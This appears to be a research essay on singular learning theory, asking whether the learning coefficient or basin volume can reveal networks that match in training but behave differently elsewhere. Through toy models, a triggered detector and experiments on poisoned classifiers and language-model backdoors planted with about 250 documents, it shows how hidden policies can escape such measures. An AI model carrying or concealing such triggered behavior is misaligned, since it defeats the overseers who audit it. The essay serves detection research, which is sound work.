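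Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgments vary with the order of the questions. No one has found a simple procedure for deriving such a pair from behavior.

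The conjecture may be wrong, because the absurd pairs contain a full specification of the behavior. The shortest specification might be "apply this planner to this reward", with the person's actual planner and actual reward. The reasonable pair would then be slightly shorter than the absurd ones, and a search for the shortest program would reach it first. Complicated human biases do not weaken this objection, because they make the behavior complicated too. The argument for the conjecture might also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe, since one could likewise "explain" the history of the universe with initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing.

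I think the reply weakens the conjecture much more than it weakens the mirror-image result. Even if the reasonable pair is the shortest, its mirror image is only a few bits longer, and the choice of programming language can change which is shorter. For example, the backward agent may well have the shorter program in a language whose basic search instruction finds the smallest value.

All the planner-reward pairs that fit an agent's complete behavior predict the same actions, so the ambiguity is harmless if we only want to know what the agent will do. It causes trouble when someone builds a system to pursue the inferred reward, or when the agent's planning improves while its reward stays the same. A network's training record shows only part of its behavior, so someone who sees only that record also faces Goodman's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences takes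 normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply.

### Does the learning coefficient escape the language problem?

The "language" of a neural network is its architecture, which determines which function each setting of the weights computes. λ stays the same under smooth changes of coordinates in weight space, but changing the architecture can change λ for the same function.

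Two machines with a single weight u illustrate this. One computes (1 + u³)·x² and the other u³·x². Both can express every multiple of x² and nothing else. The table gives λ for each machine under squared-error loss, both when the correct function is x² and when it is zero everywhere.

| Machine | Function | Weight | Excess loss nearby, up to a constant | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + u³)·x² | x² | u = 0 | u⁶ | 1/6 |
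| (1 + u³)·x² | zero | u = −1 | (u + 1)² | 1/2 |
| u³·x² | x² | u = 1 | (u − 1)² | 1/2 |
| u³·x² | zero | u = 0 | u⁶ | 1/6 |

Measured by λ, x² is simpler than zero in the first machine but more complex in the second. A smooth, invertible change of the weight would preserve λ, so no such change turns one machine into the other. The machines differ as a speaker of "green" differs from a speaker of "grue".

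Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, makes this dependence the main objection to the theory as an explanation of why neural networks generalize. A network with 500,000 weights that learns from 50,000 images of digits does well on new images, but a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points should do badly. According to Skalse, the difference has to come from the prior over weights and from the map that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both, so it cannot explain why the functions a network favors are the ones we consider natural, and low λ need not go together with low complexity.

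Skalse's example is a machine with fifteen weights that computes polynomials up to degree four. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The only data point is the value 1 at x = 1. Every polynomial that fits this point has λ = 1/2, contrary to Skalse's claim that x⁴ has the lowest λ among the natural solutions even though a simpler polynomial would be the better guess. With enough different inputs to determine the polynomial, the constant 1 and x⁴ both have λ = 5/2, and the constant has the higher multiplicity (11 against 7), which favors it slightly. The general objection still holds, though, as the one-weight machines show.

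Daniel Murfet replied in the comments that he was unsure which solution in the example had the lower λ, but he accepted that one can build a machine in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher λ. He sees no contradiction, because λ was never meant to measure a function's intrinsic complexity. Program length measures the information needed to specify a machine from scratch, while λ describes the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right within a given model.

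Murfet then separated two questions that people often treat as one. The first is how a model with far more weights than data points can generalize at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, subject to open points such as whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. He conceded that the theory in its current form gives no deep reason for this, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

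They still disagreed about how much the theory contributes to the second question. Murfet pointed to a formula in which the expected error on new data is approximately the best achievable loss plus (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, is another quantity from the theory. The question is then why networks have low λ and ν on natural data. Skalse called this relevant but thought that studying the map from weights to functions would lead to an answer sooner. Skalse also expects low λ to go along with simplicity in real neural networks, though the mathematics doesn't imply this.

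### Program length and its constant

One way to support that belief is to treat a network as a rough computer whose weights are its program. Lucius sketches this idea in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Kaarel and Dmitry. On a universal computer, exponentially more programs of a given length carry out a simple hypothesis than a complicated one, because the simple one leaves more of the program free to vary. If an architecture is enough like a universal computer, simple functions should likewise occupy exponentially more of weight space. This would tie volume in weight space to program length, which Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, uses to set its prior.

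Lucius calls the account an oversimplified story that holds only for architectures of the right sort. Dmitry objects that it leaves out what gradient descent can find. A standard example is parity, where the network must determine whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of its input bits is odd. Training cannot reach the most efficient solution from a generic starting point, even though that solution exists.

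Even if the analogy holds, program length also depends on the choice of language. According to the invariance theorem, changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program for any object by at most a constant, which is the length of a translator between the languages. The constant is the same for every object, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it can be arbitrarily large for a badly chosen pair of languages.

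When hypotheses disagree about the data, the constant in the invariance theorem matters less as the data accumulate. If a language puts the true hypothesis at a disadvantage of 1,000 bits, and each example favors the truth by 0.01 bits on average, the disadvantage is gone after about 100,000 examples. But "green" and "grue" agree on every example before t, so those examples never reduce the gap between them. Suppose the shortest program for green takes 100 bits in one language and the shortest for grue takes 150, and that the lengths are swapped in another language. Both languages satisfy the invariance theorem with a constant of 50 bits. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favors green by 2⁵⁰ to 1 in the first language and grue by 2⁵⁰ to 1 in the second, however many emeralds we have seen before t. A learner with such a prior makes only a limited total error once emeralds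 from after t arrive, but we can't use that limit to predict what the first one will look like.

Learning theory gives a practical reason to prefer short hypotheses in a language fixed beforehand. Few hypotheses are short, so a short one that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) defend algorithms built on this principle against Daniel Herrmann's argument that equally efficient algorithms could favor the most complex hypotheses. But the guarantee applies only to new data from the same distribution, where green and grue make the same predictions.

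λ enters the odds differently from program length. The advantage of a shorter program stays fixed as the data grow, whereas the advantage of a lower λ grows with log n. More data can therefore keep shifting the odds between two solutions that agree on every training input, provided that their learning coefficients differ.

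## Can solutions that agree on all training inputs have different learning coefficients?

Yes, because the learning coefficient λ depends on the loss at neighboring weights as well as at the solution. Two networks can give identical outputs on every training input, and so have the same loss, while small changes to their weights raise that loss at different rates. The posterior favors the network with the lower λ, but models small enough to solve by hand show that λ does not determine whether that network behaves well on other inputs.

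### The argument in two premises

1. The excess loss K(w) depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the support, as in the bracket task. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs there therefore have the same K, and also the same loss on any training sample.
2. The learning coefficient at a solution depends on K at the neighboring weights. Two solutions can arrive at the same outputs in different ways, and a small change to the weights may then do more damage to one than to the other.

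So the loss cannot distinguish the two solutions, but λ sometimes can. Changing the weights slightly changes the function the network computes, but K still averages over the same training inputs. Any difference in λ therefore comes from how the solutions process the training data. It can be linked to their behavior on other inputs only through the architecture, by way of weights that affect the network's behavior on both the training data and those other inputs.

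### Model A: one λ for every behavior

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In training, x₁ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₂ is always 0. The observed output is the correct output plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, so K is half the average squared difference between the model's output and the correct one.

Model A computes f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, and the correct output in training is a₀·x₁. Since x₂ is always 0, the weight b drops out:

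K = ½(a − a₀)².

The zero-loss set is the line a = a₀. Near any point on it, K has the same shape as w² in the earlier table, so λ = 1/2 whether b is 0 or 1,000. On the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, which does not appear in training, the model outputs b. The solutions on the line therefore give every possible output on this input, and they all have the same λ.

No measure computed from K alone can depend on b, because moving along the line changes b but leaves K unchanged at the solution and at all its neighbors. The same holds in a large network for any weights that affect the output only on inputs outside the support. Something other than the training loss, such as the starting weights, must determine b.

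If x₂ also varies in training, taking the values 1 and −1 independently of x₁, and the correct output is a₀·x₁ + b₀·x₂, then

K = ½(a − a₀)² + ½(b − b₀)².

The architecture is the same as before, but now λ = 1 and the only solution has b = b₀. Lau and colleagues point out that λ depends on the data distribution in singular models, whereas in regular models it is always d/2. In Model A, the lower value of 1/2 reflects a gap in the data. A low λ may mean that a network has found a simple solution, or that the training inputs don't constrain some of its weights.

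### Model B: the favored solutions are the undetermined ones

In Model A, λ is the same at every solution. Model B has two kinds of solutions with different λ. It computes

f = u·v²·x₁ + u·x₂,

and the correct output is always 0. The training inputs are the ones that gave λ = 1/2 in Model A, with x₂ = 0 throughout, so

K = ½u²v⁴.

The loss is zero when u = 0 or v = 0, so the zero-loss set is two lines that cross at the origin.

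- **On the line u = 0**, away from the crossing, v is roughly constant nearby and K behaves like u². This gives λ = 1/2. The model outputs 0 for every input, including inputs with x₂ = 1.
- **On the line v = 0**, away from the crossing, u is roughly constant nearby and K behaves like v⁴. This gives λ = 1/4. The model outputs u·x₂, so its answer at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 is u, which can be any number.

At the crossing, λ is also 1/4, as the earlier table gives for a²b⁴. All these solutions output 0 on every training input, yet their λ differs, which illustrates the second premise. The posterior favors the line v = 0, with odds that grow like n^(1/4), but the output at x₂ = 1 is undetermined on that line. The solutions with the higher λ are guaranteed to output 0 at x₂ = 1.

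It would be wrong to conclude that low λ goes with unpredictable behavior. Model C differs from Model B in a single letter:

f = u·v²·x₁ + v·x₂.

With x₂ = 0 in training, this model has the same K as Model B, so it has the same solutions and the same λ at each of them. This time the solutions on the line v = 0 output 0 everywhere, and those on the line u = 0 output v·x₂.

| Model | Solutions | λ | Output at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
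|---|---|---|---|
| A | a = a₀, any b | 1/2 | b |
| B | u = 0, v not 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | v = 0, any u | 1/4 | u |
| C | u = 0, v not 0 | 1/2 | v |
| C | v = 0, any u | 1/4 | 0 |

Models B and C have the same K at every setting of the weights, so we cannot tell them apart from K alone. We can calculate from K that the posterior favors v = 0, but not whether the resulting model always answers 0 on the new input or could answer anything. That depends on how the model uses x₂.

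In Model B, λ can also differ between solutions that behave identically on all inputs, inside and outside the support. The model outputs 0 for every x₁ and x₂ both at u = 0, v = 1 and at u = 0, v = 0, but λ is 1/2 at the first point and 1/4 at the second. Selecting solutions by λ can therefore favor one implementation over another with the same behavior, and a family of solutions that behave differently can share one λ.

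Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues claim that when networks match in training but generalize differently, the cause is a difference in their internal algorithms. If so, measures that respond to internal structure should be useful. The claim may often be true of large networks, but two copies of Model A with b = 0 and b = 3 multiply and add in exactly the same way. They differ only in the value of b, which has no effect on their outputs for the training data.

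### Programs with the same outputs

Models B and C are contrived, so one may doubt that implementation affects λ in more realistic systems. The most thorough theoretical treatment of this question is *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025), which studies computer programs in the form of Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along a tape of symbols, following a finite table of rules. Given the current symbol and the machine's internal state, a rule determines which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move.

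A table of rules is discrete, but λ is defined for weights that vary continuously. Murfet and Troiani therefore suppose the device running the program can misread each entry in the table, and they treat the probabilities of these misreadings as the weights. An ordinary program is the point where all these probabilities are zero. Around that point, the loss depends on how often misreadings change the program's answers on the training inputs. If most misreadings leave the answers unchanged, the loss is flat there.

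One of their programs accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. They run it for two steps on six strings (`A`, `B`, `AB`, `BA`, `AA` and `BB`). Its table can be misread in 30 ways, and 24 of these misreadings, occurring once, don't change the answer on any of the six strings. The loss also has no curvature along two combinations of the other six, so it curves in only four of 30 directions.

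Ten of the 24 harmless misreadings are in rules the program never uses, because it stops moving once it finds an A and so never reads a B or a blank after that. If the training strings had been only `A` and `AA`, the rule for reading a B before any A has appeared would also have been unused. Programs with different entries in that rule would disagree about the string `B` but have the same training loss, which is the same situation as in Model A.

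Murfet and Troiani also prove a bound that links λ to how a program works. Suppose that only d misreadings can occur, and that the program still gives the right answers after any C of them. Then λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). With no protection (C = 0), this is the usual bound of d/2. For the 24 harmless misreadings above, C is at least 1, which lowers the bound from 12 to 6. A program with built-in error correction can therefore have a lower λ than one that computes the same function without it. But an upper bound alone doesn't show that two given programs differ in λ. When Murfet and Troiani compared two programs for finding an A, looking at one particular misreading, λ was 1/2 for both.

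Internal model selection applies to programs too, so the posterior can give more weight to one correct program than to another because of its internal structure. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism and conclude that the posterior favors programs that predict "properly" as well as accurately. They warn that smaller terms in the free energy may matter a good deal for programs. Which program counts as proper also depends on the device that runs it, because if the device had a built-in shortcut for part of a computation, λ would not reflect that part's structure. As Model B shows, the program with the lowest λ on the training inputs need not behave as its designer wanted on other inputs.

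### A mouse that goes to the corner

A direct test on neural networks would take two policies that are equally good on a set of inputs and estimate λ for both using only those inputs. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained networks to steer a mouse to cheese in an 11-by-11 grid, where shorter routes earn more reward. They used regret, the shortfall from the best possible average reward, instead of the loss, and proved a version of the free energy formula for it.

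In some of the training levels the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was in a random place. When 60 percent of the levels had randomly placed cheese, the networks typically went through a long stage of heading for the corner, picking up the cheese if it lay on a shortest route there. Later they learned to go to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 networks, the average estimate of the learning coefficient λ was 126 during the corner stage and 329 during the cheese stage.

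Elliott and colleagues then re-estimated λ using only levels with the cheese in the corner. Both policies have zero regret on those levels, just as both bracket rules fit every training string. The switch from one policy to the other still often appeared as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope. But the estimates varied much more than on the full mixture of levels, both over time within a network and between networks.

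This supports the second premise in a network with 15 convolutional layers. It is weaker as evidence that λ could identify a network's policy. A spike shows when something changes during training, so an auditor who receives only the finished network can't look for one. These networks had also seen random levels in training, and only the estimates were restricted to corner levels. A network trained on corner levels alone would have had no training pressure to develop the machinery for finding cheese elsewhere, so the two policies might look more alike.

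### The same argument for basin volume

Basin volume at a fixed threshold depends on K and the prior, so both premises apply here too. In Model A, the weights with K ≤ 0.01 form a strip that extends 0.14 to either side of the line a = a₀. Scherlis and Belrose count the weights that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the low-loss region. For both b = 0 and b = 3, that is the whole strip, so the two solutions have the same basin volume under any prior. If we counted only weights within a fixed distance of each solution, a prior centered on zero would give b = 0 the larger volume, but the training data would not contribute to the difference.

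In Model B, volume depends on the size of u, but λ does not. Along the line v = 0, the strip of weights with K ≤ 0.01 extends 0.38 to either side at u = 1 and 0.19 at u = 4, so solutions with smaller outputs at x₂ = 1 have more low-loss volume around them. This happens because u multiplies both x₁ and x₂. The strip narrows in the same way in Model C, but every solution on that line outputs 0, so the narrowing is unrelated to behavior. Volume, like λ, can be related to off-distribution behavior if the architecture links the two, but we cannot tell from K whether it does.

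Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. For the "poisoned" version, they added a term to the loss that encouraged bad performance on a separate set of images. Both versions reached low loss on the clean training images and behaved indistinguishably on them, but the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, measured on those images alone.

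The result is encouraging for detecting hidden bad behavior, with two reservations. The poisoned network's volume was larger than the other's for much of training and fell below it only after about 30,000 steps. More importantly, the result depends on how the network produces its bad answers. Here the same weights probably had to classify some images well and others badly, which would leave them less room to vary. If a network produced its bad answers with weights that clean images never use, it would be like Model A, and measurements on clean images would show no difference.

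### Is exact agreement realistic?

Everything so far assumes that some inputs have probability exactly zero. But when a language model is trained on much of the internet, almost any short text may have some chance of appearing in the training data. If every input has positive probability, two solutions that behave differently can't both have zero excess loss K.

A mathematical version of this objection doesn't depend on rare inputs. If a network uses a smooth activation such as tanh, its output is an analytic function of its inputs. Two analytic functions that agree throughout a region of input space, however small, agree everywhere. If the training inputs filled such a region, exact agreement in training would therefore force exact agreement in use. The theorem doesn't apply to Model A, because its training inputs lie on a line (x₂ = 0) and don't fill any region of the plane. It doesn't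 apply to language models either, because their inputs are sequences of discrete tokens, which also don't fill a region. Even where the theorem applies, it has little practical use because it doesn't cover near agreement. The function (x/10)²⁰ is within 10⁻²⁰ of zero for every x between −1 and 1, but at x = 20 it is about a million.

For rare inputs, we can put the objection to Model A directly. Let x₂ be 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of x₁. Then

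K = ½(a − a₀)² + ½p(b − b₀)².

For every positive p, λ = 1 and the only solution is b = b₀. At p = 0, λ = 1/2 and b is free. So the objection is correct in the limit of infinite data. The learning coefficient jumps when p becomes positive because it describes thresholds approaching zero, and at a low enough threshold even one input in a billion matters.

A network trained on a finite sample is not at that limit. An error of 1 in b adds p/2 to the average loss per example. If p is one in a billion and there are ten million examples, the expected increase in loss over the whole sample is 0.005, which changes the posterior odds by about half a percent. The data provide strong evidence for the right value of b only once there are several times 1/p examples. For smaller samples, the model behaves as if x₂ were always 0.

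Estimates of λ can also miss a weight that affects only rare inputs. For the loss above, we can calculate exactly what the sampling method described earlier would give, where nβ is the strength of the loss and γ is the strength of the spring. The weight a adds ½·nβ/(nβ + γ) to the estimate, and b adds ½·nβp/(nβp + γ). Elliott and colleagues used nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200. With those settings, a adds 0.42, and if x₂ is 1 in one of every thousand examples, b adds 0.0025. The true λ is 1, but the estimate is 0.42, almost exactly what it would be if x₂ never varied.

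A small difference in loss also doesn't guarantee that the posterior favors the more accurate solution, as we saw in the earlier comparison of a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one. The mouse experiment involves the same trade-off, because its training data include some examples that distinguish the two policies. The corner policy has regret only on the random levels, so its total regret is proportional to their share. The same n/log n rule, with regret in place of loss, gives the number of episodes at which the posterior switches to the cheese policy. If the gap in λ is 200, roughly the difference between the two average estimates, and the gap in regret is 0.001, the switch comes at about 3 million episodes. With a tenth as many random levels and the same gap in λ, it comes at about 35 million.

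These figures are for the Bayesian posterior, but the networks that Elliott and colleagues trained by gradient descent showed the same pattern, even though random levels were common. In one run where random levels made up 60 percent of the total, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 training steps, so stopping there would have produced a network with the wrong goal. With no random levels, the gap in regret is zero, and differences in accuracy cannot make the posterior switch, however many training episodes are added.

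## Does behavior seen only outside training use parameters that the learning coefficient counts?

Behavior seen only outside training often uses no parameters that the learning coefficient λ counts. A weight raises λ only if changing it damages the network's outputs on training inputs, and a large hidden policy may contain no such weights. A network that follows one policy in training and another elsewhere may therefore have no higher λ than a network with a single policy, even if it needs more weights to store both policies and switch between them. This depends on how much of the hidden policy the network uses on training inputs.

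### Weights that training inputs never use

In Model A, the weight b multiplies x₂, which is always 0 in training, and λ is 1/2 whatever b is. If we replace b with the output of a network of any size, even one with a million weights, λ is still 1/2.

Murfet and Troiani consider a machine that classifies its input and then runs one of two separate blocks of rules. For each entry i in the rule table and each input x, they define gᵢ(x) as the number of single misreadings of that entry that change the answer on x. The curvature of the loss in directions i and j is proportional to the average of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x) over the training inputs. A misreading in the second block cannot change the answer on an input that goes to the first. So if no training input goes to the second block, gᵢ(x) is zero on every training input for every entry i in that block, and the loss has no curvature in any of those directions,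 however many rules the block contains.

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) sketches a link between λ and program length for machines whose training strings contain only some of the available symbols. It measures length as the number of states times the number of symbols a program uses. A machine with N symbols and M states has N·M rules, and each rule can go wrong in N + M ways. If a correct program uses only N′ symbols and M′ states, errors in the other rules alone do no harm, so λ is at most ½·N′·M′·(N + M). This bound is lower for shorter programs. But the N′·M′ rules don't include those for symbols that never occur in training, so a program could respond to such symbols in an elaborate way without raising the bound.

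### Machinery that has to stay silent in training

A hidden policy may need a detector that examines every input, including the training inputs, and reacts only to a trigger. Model D has one:

f = a·x₁ + v·max(0, u·x₂ − t).

As before, x₁ is 1 or −1 and the correct output is a₀·x₁. This time x₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability in training, and the trigger is x₂ = 3. With u = 1 and t = 2, the detector's internal value u·x₂ − t is −2 or −1 on training inputs, so the detector outputs 0. On the trigger it outputs 1, which shifts the model's answer by v.

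The weights u and t are used on every training input, but the result is always at least 1 below the threshold, so v multiplies zero. Small changes to u and t don't alter this. Near this solution K = ½(a − a₀)², so λ is 1/2 whether v is 0 or 1,000.

A smooth activation never switches off completely. Suppose we replace the maximum with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = u·x₂ − t, and set u = 10 and t = 20. The detector now outputs 0.99995 on the trigger, 0.000045 when x₂ = 1 and practically nothing when x₂ = 0. The leak makes the training loss depend on v:

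K = ½(a − a₀)² + ½δv², with δ ≈ 10⁻⁹.

Only v = 0 now has exactly zero loss, and λ there is 1, so the learning coefficient counts v in full. But λ describes the volume of the low-loss region only when the loss threshold ε is extremely small. A shift of v = 1 has an excess loss of about 5·10⁻¹⁰, and at ε = 0.01, v can be as large as 4,400 without leaving the low-loss region. The evidence against v = 1 reaches one unit of log-odds after about two billion training examples. With far fewer examples, the model behaves as if the threshold were hard.

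Other weights may also cancel the leak. If we add c + e·x₂ to the model's output, the new weights c and e can offset the leak at both training values of x₂ for any v. Every v then has zero loss again, and λ is 3/2 at all of them, including v = 0.

### Machinery shared with the training behavior

The hidden block in the two-block machine is still connected to the rest through the classifier, which handles every training input. Let s be the probability that a misreading sends a training input to the hidden block, and r the probability that this block then gives a wrong answer. The probability of a wrong answer by this route is sr. In Murfet and Troiani's setting, the excess loss near a correct program behaves like the square of the probability of a wrong answer, here s²r².

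If the hidden block would answer training inputs wrongly, r is close to 1, the loss behaves like s², and the switch adds 1/2 to λ, however long the hidden program is. If the hidden block would answer training inputs correctly, as either bracket rule would, a misrouted input still gets the right answer. The loss s²r² then has the same form as a²b² in the earlier table. λ is still 1/2, but the multiplicity is 2, so a hidden policy that agrees with the training data has slightly more low-loss volume than one that would fail on it.

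λ can differ more between networks when their behavior outside training follows from how they compute their training answers. The two bracket rules may be an example, since tracking depth and comparing totals require different weights. The λ of two such networks could differ by many units, and the odds between them would then keep changing as the data grow. But this difference comes from how the networks process the training strings, and the method with the lower λ need not lead to the behavior we want, as in the case of Models B and C.

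### The cost that does not grow with the data

Weights that are unused on the training data must still take particular values for the network to have a particular hidden policy. This requirement affects the bounded term of the free energy.

Take a region of weights with zero training loss and the same λ and m throughout, and suppose that a fraction p of it has a certain behavior outside the support. The low-loss volume with that behavior is p times the total at every small ε, so its free energy is higher by log(1/p), whatever n is. In Model D with the hard threshold, fix u = 1 and let the prior spread t evenly between 0 and 10. The detector is silent in training if t is at least 1, and it fires on the trigger if t is below 3. The fraction is 2/9, and the cost is 1.5 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

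A behavior that takes 20 bits to specify occupies a fraction 2⁻²⁰ of the region, which adds 13.9 nats to its free energy. Increasing λ by 1 adds log n nats.

| Training examples | Cost of a 20-bit behavior (nats) | Cost of a gap of 1 in λ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 13.9 | 20.7 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 13.9 | 27.6 |

Neither term is negligible at realistic sample sizes, and a comparison based on λ alone would leave out both. A policy that takes 1,000 bits to specify adds 693 nats, about as much as a gap of 50 in λ adds at a million examples, or a gap of 25 at a trillion.

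The 13.9-nat penalty is relative to the whole flat region. The odds between two behaviors depend on the ratio of the fractions of that region they occupy. If sensible behavior on the unseen inputs also takes 20 bits to specify, the harmful alternative is just as likely. In Model A with an even prior, for example, b is as likely to fall within 0.01 of zero as within 0.01 of 3.

The information needed to specify the behavior also stays constant only if we fix the precision. If we required b to lie within a distance of its target that shrinks like 1/√n, the fraction would shrink at the same rate and the information needed would grow by ½·log n, just as if the training data had constrained b. *From SLT to AIT*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, uses a volume that includes this precision. It counts the weights whose predictions stay within a tolerance of a reference network's on every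 possible input, not just on average over the training inputs. In Model A, this tolerance restricts b as well as a. The essay leaves open how fast the volume shrinks in real networks and whether sampling could estimate it.

### Description length

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives λ from the problem of sending data in as few bits as possible. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture, and the sender wants to transmit n training examples. The sender first transmits a setting of the weights, then the examples in a code based on the predictions the network makes with those weights, so that well-predicted examples take few bits.

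Specifying the weights more precisely lengthens the first part of the message but shortens the second. The total is shortest when the weights are just precise enough to keep the excess loss around 1/n. Specifying a region that fills a fraction V of the weight space takes log(1/V) nats. For the region with excess loss up to about 1/n, the volume law gives λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded term. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code exists whose total length exceeds by this amount the ideal length for a sender who already knows the true distribution. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the network can represent that distribution exactly.

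The receiver needs the network only to decode training examples, so any weights in the named region work. The message therefore does not specify what the network does on inputs outside the support. To send the 20-bit hidden policy as well, the sender would need to add 20 bits, regardless of the number of training examples.

A less formal argument in the paper applies λ to rounding weights, a standard way of shrinking models. It sets the volume of a grid cell equal to the volume of the low-loss region, which gives about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. At ε = 0.01, that is 3.3 bits for a regular model, where λ = d/2, and 0.7 bits if λ is a tenth of d. However, a cell of equal volume may not fit inside the region, which may be long and thin.

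Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship between the estimated learning coefficient λ and compressibility in Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. At a series of points in training, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the loss within 0.5 of the original. Over long stretches of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98). The agreement is encouraging, but both quantities tend to rise during training, and any two such quantities would agree to some extent. When they compressed the models by splitting weight matrices into smaller factors, the relationship was looser, and for the largest model it flattened late in training.

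The estimates are also far too low to use in the formula directly. They are in the hundreds, and a λ of 500 in the largest model would imply less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The estimates may still rank checkpoints of one model correctly.

The paper notes that compression is always relative to a dataset, and the choice of dataset determines which abilities the compressed model keeps. For example, rounding b in Model A to the nearest hundred would not change the training loss.

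### Short programs and degenerate ones

In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet argues that low λ is different from short code, using programs whose code the machine sometimes misreads. A symbol that has no effect on the answer adds nothing to λ, and a symbol that matters adds at most 1/2. A symbol adds at most 1/4 if the program still gives the right answer after any single misreading of it, because the probability of a wrong answer is then proportional to the square of the error rate, and the loss to the fourth power of the error rate.

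Majority voting illustrates the difference. Suppose a program has k places where a misreading makes the answer wrong, and one run goes wrong with small probability E. Assume the vote itself never fails.

| Arrangement | Weights that matter | Probability of a wrong answer | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | k | E | k/2 |
| Three runs of the same code, then a vote | k | about 3E² | k/4 |
| Three separate copies of the code, then a vote | 3k | about E₁E₂ + E₁E₃ + E₂E₃ | 3k/4 |

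Running the same code three times halves λ without making the code longer. Three separate copies triple the number of weights but raise λ by only 50%. Murfet and Troiani caution that a bound for programs with error correction does not automatically apply when the error correction itself can fail.

The third arrangement can also hold two policies at once. Suppose two of the copies follow Equal-Count and the third follows Nested, with k weights that matter in each copy. All three agree on every training string, so λ is 3k/4. On the excluded strings, Equal-Count wins the vote. With two copies following Nested instead, Nested wins and λ is still 3k/4. If every extra policy added its full number of weights, λ would be 3k/2.

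Murfet leaves open whether training neural networks favors error correction. A possible example is the "backup heads" researchers have observed in transformers, which are attention heads that can take over when another head fails.

### What an estimator would register

Even a perfect estimate of the learning coefficient λ would not reflect a constant factor in the low-loss volume, such as 2⁻²⁰, because that factor does not change how the volume scales with ε.

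Practical estimates also miss weights that the training data constrain only weakly, as the earlier calculation for rare inputs showed. A weight with curvature κ in the loss adds ½·nβκ/(nβκ + γ) to the estimate, which approaches 1/2 for large κ and equals 1/4 when κ = γ/(nβ). Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for their Pythia models, so a weight would need a curvature of 10 to add 1/4. A weight with curvature 1, like a in Models A and D, would add 0.045. The sigmoid detector's v, with curvature 10⁻⁹, would add about 5·10⁻¹¹. The theoretically recommended value is nβ = n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million examples, but Urdshals and colleagues found it unsuitable for stable estimates.

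Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, reach a similar conclusion by splitting the distribution of text into patterns of different sizes, called modes. If a context and its continuation occur only with each other, the size of their mode is the square root of the pair's probability, so a trigger and response that appear once in a hundred million sequences have a mode of size 0.0001. Chen and Murfet prove that if dropping the small modes hardly changes the model's loss and gradients, it hardly changes the estimated λ either. The estimate then describes a simplified version of the training distribution, and β sets how much detail that version keeps.

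Their theorem also requires the loss to curve gently near the solution. With the settings they used for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, the curvature has to stay below 30. They had no curvature measurements for large transformers, and the largest curvature in a small image classifier was about 150, so the theorem may not apply to the networks where people use the estimator. The conclusion is still plausible because it agrees with the direct calculation for a single weight.

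Basin volume includes constant factors, but it misses this one too, because in Model A it is the same for every b. Scherlis and Belrose's stricter measure, which compares outputs instead of losses, could use inputs from outside the training distribution, but it would detect the hidden behavior only if those inputs included some on which the behavior appears.

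## Do cheaply planted backdoors show that divergent behavior adds little complexity?

Planted backdoors are partial evidence that divergent behavior adds little complexity. A backdoor is behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. Researchers have added backdoors to language models with a few hundred documents, or with a small set of extra weights, and the models kept their ordinary performance. These experiments support the claim that a hidden second policy adds little complexity to a network that already has the abilities the policy needs. But they don't show that training is likely to produce such a policy when the data doesn't reward it, because in nearly all of them the training data rewarded the hidden behavior.

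### What a planted backdoor costs

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant this backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

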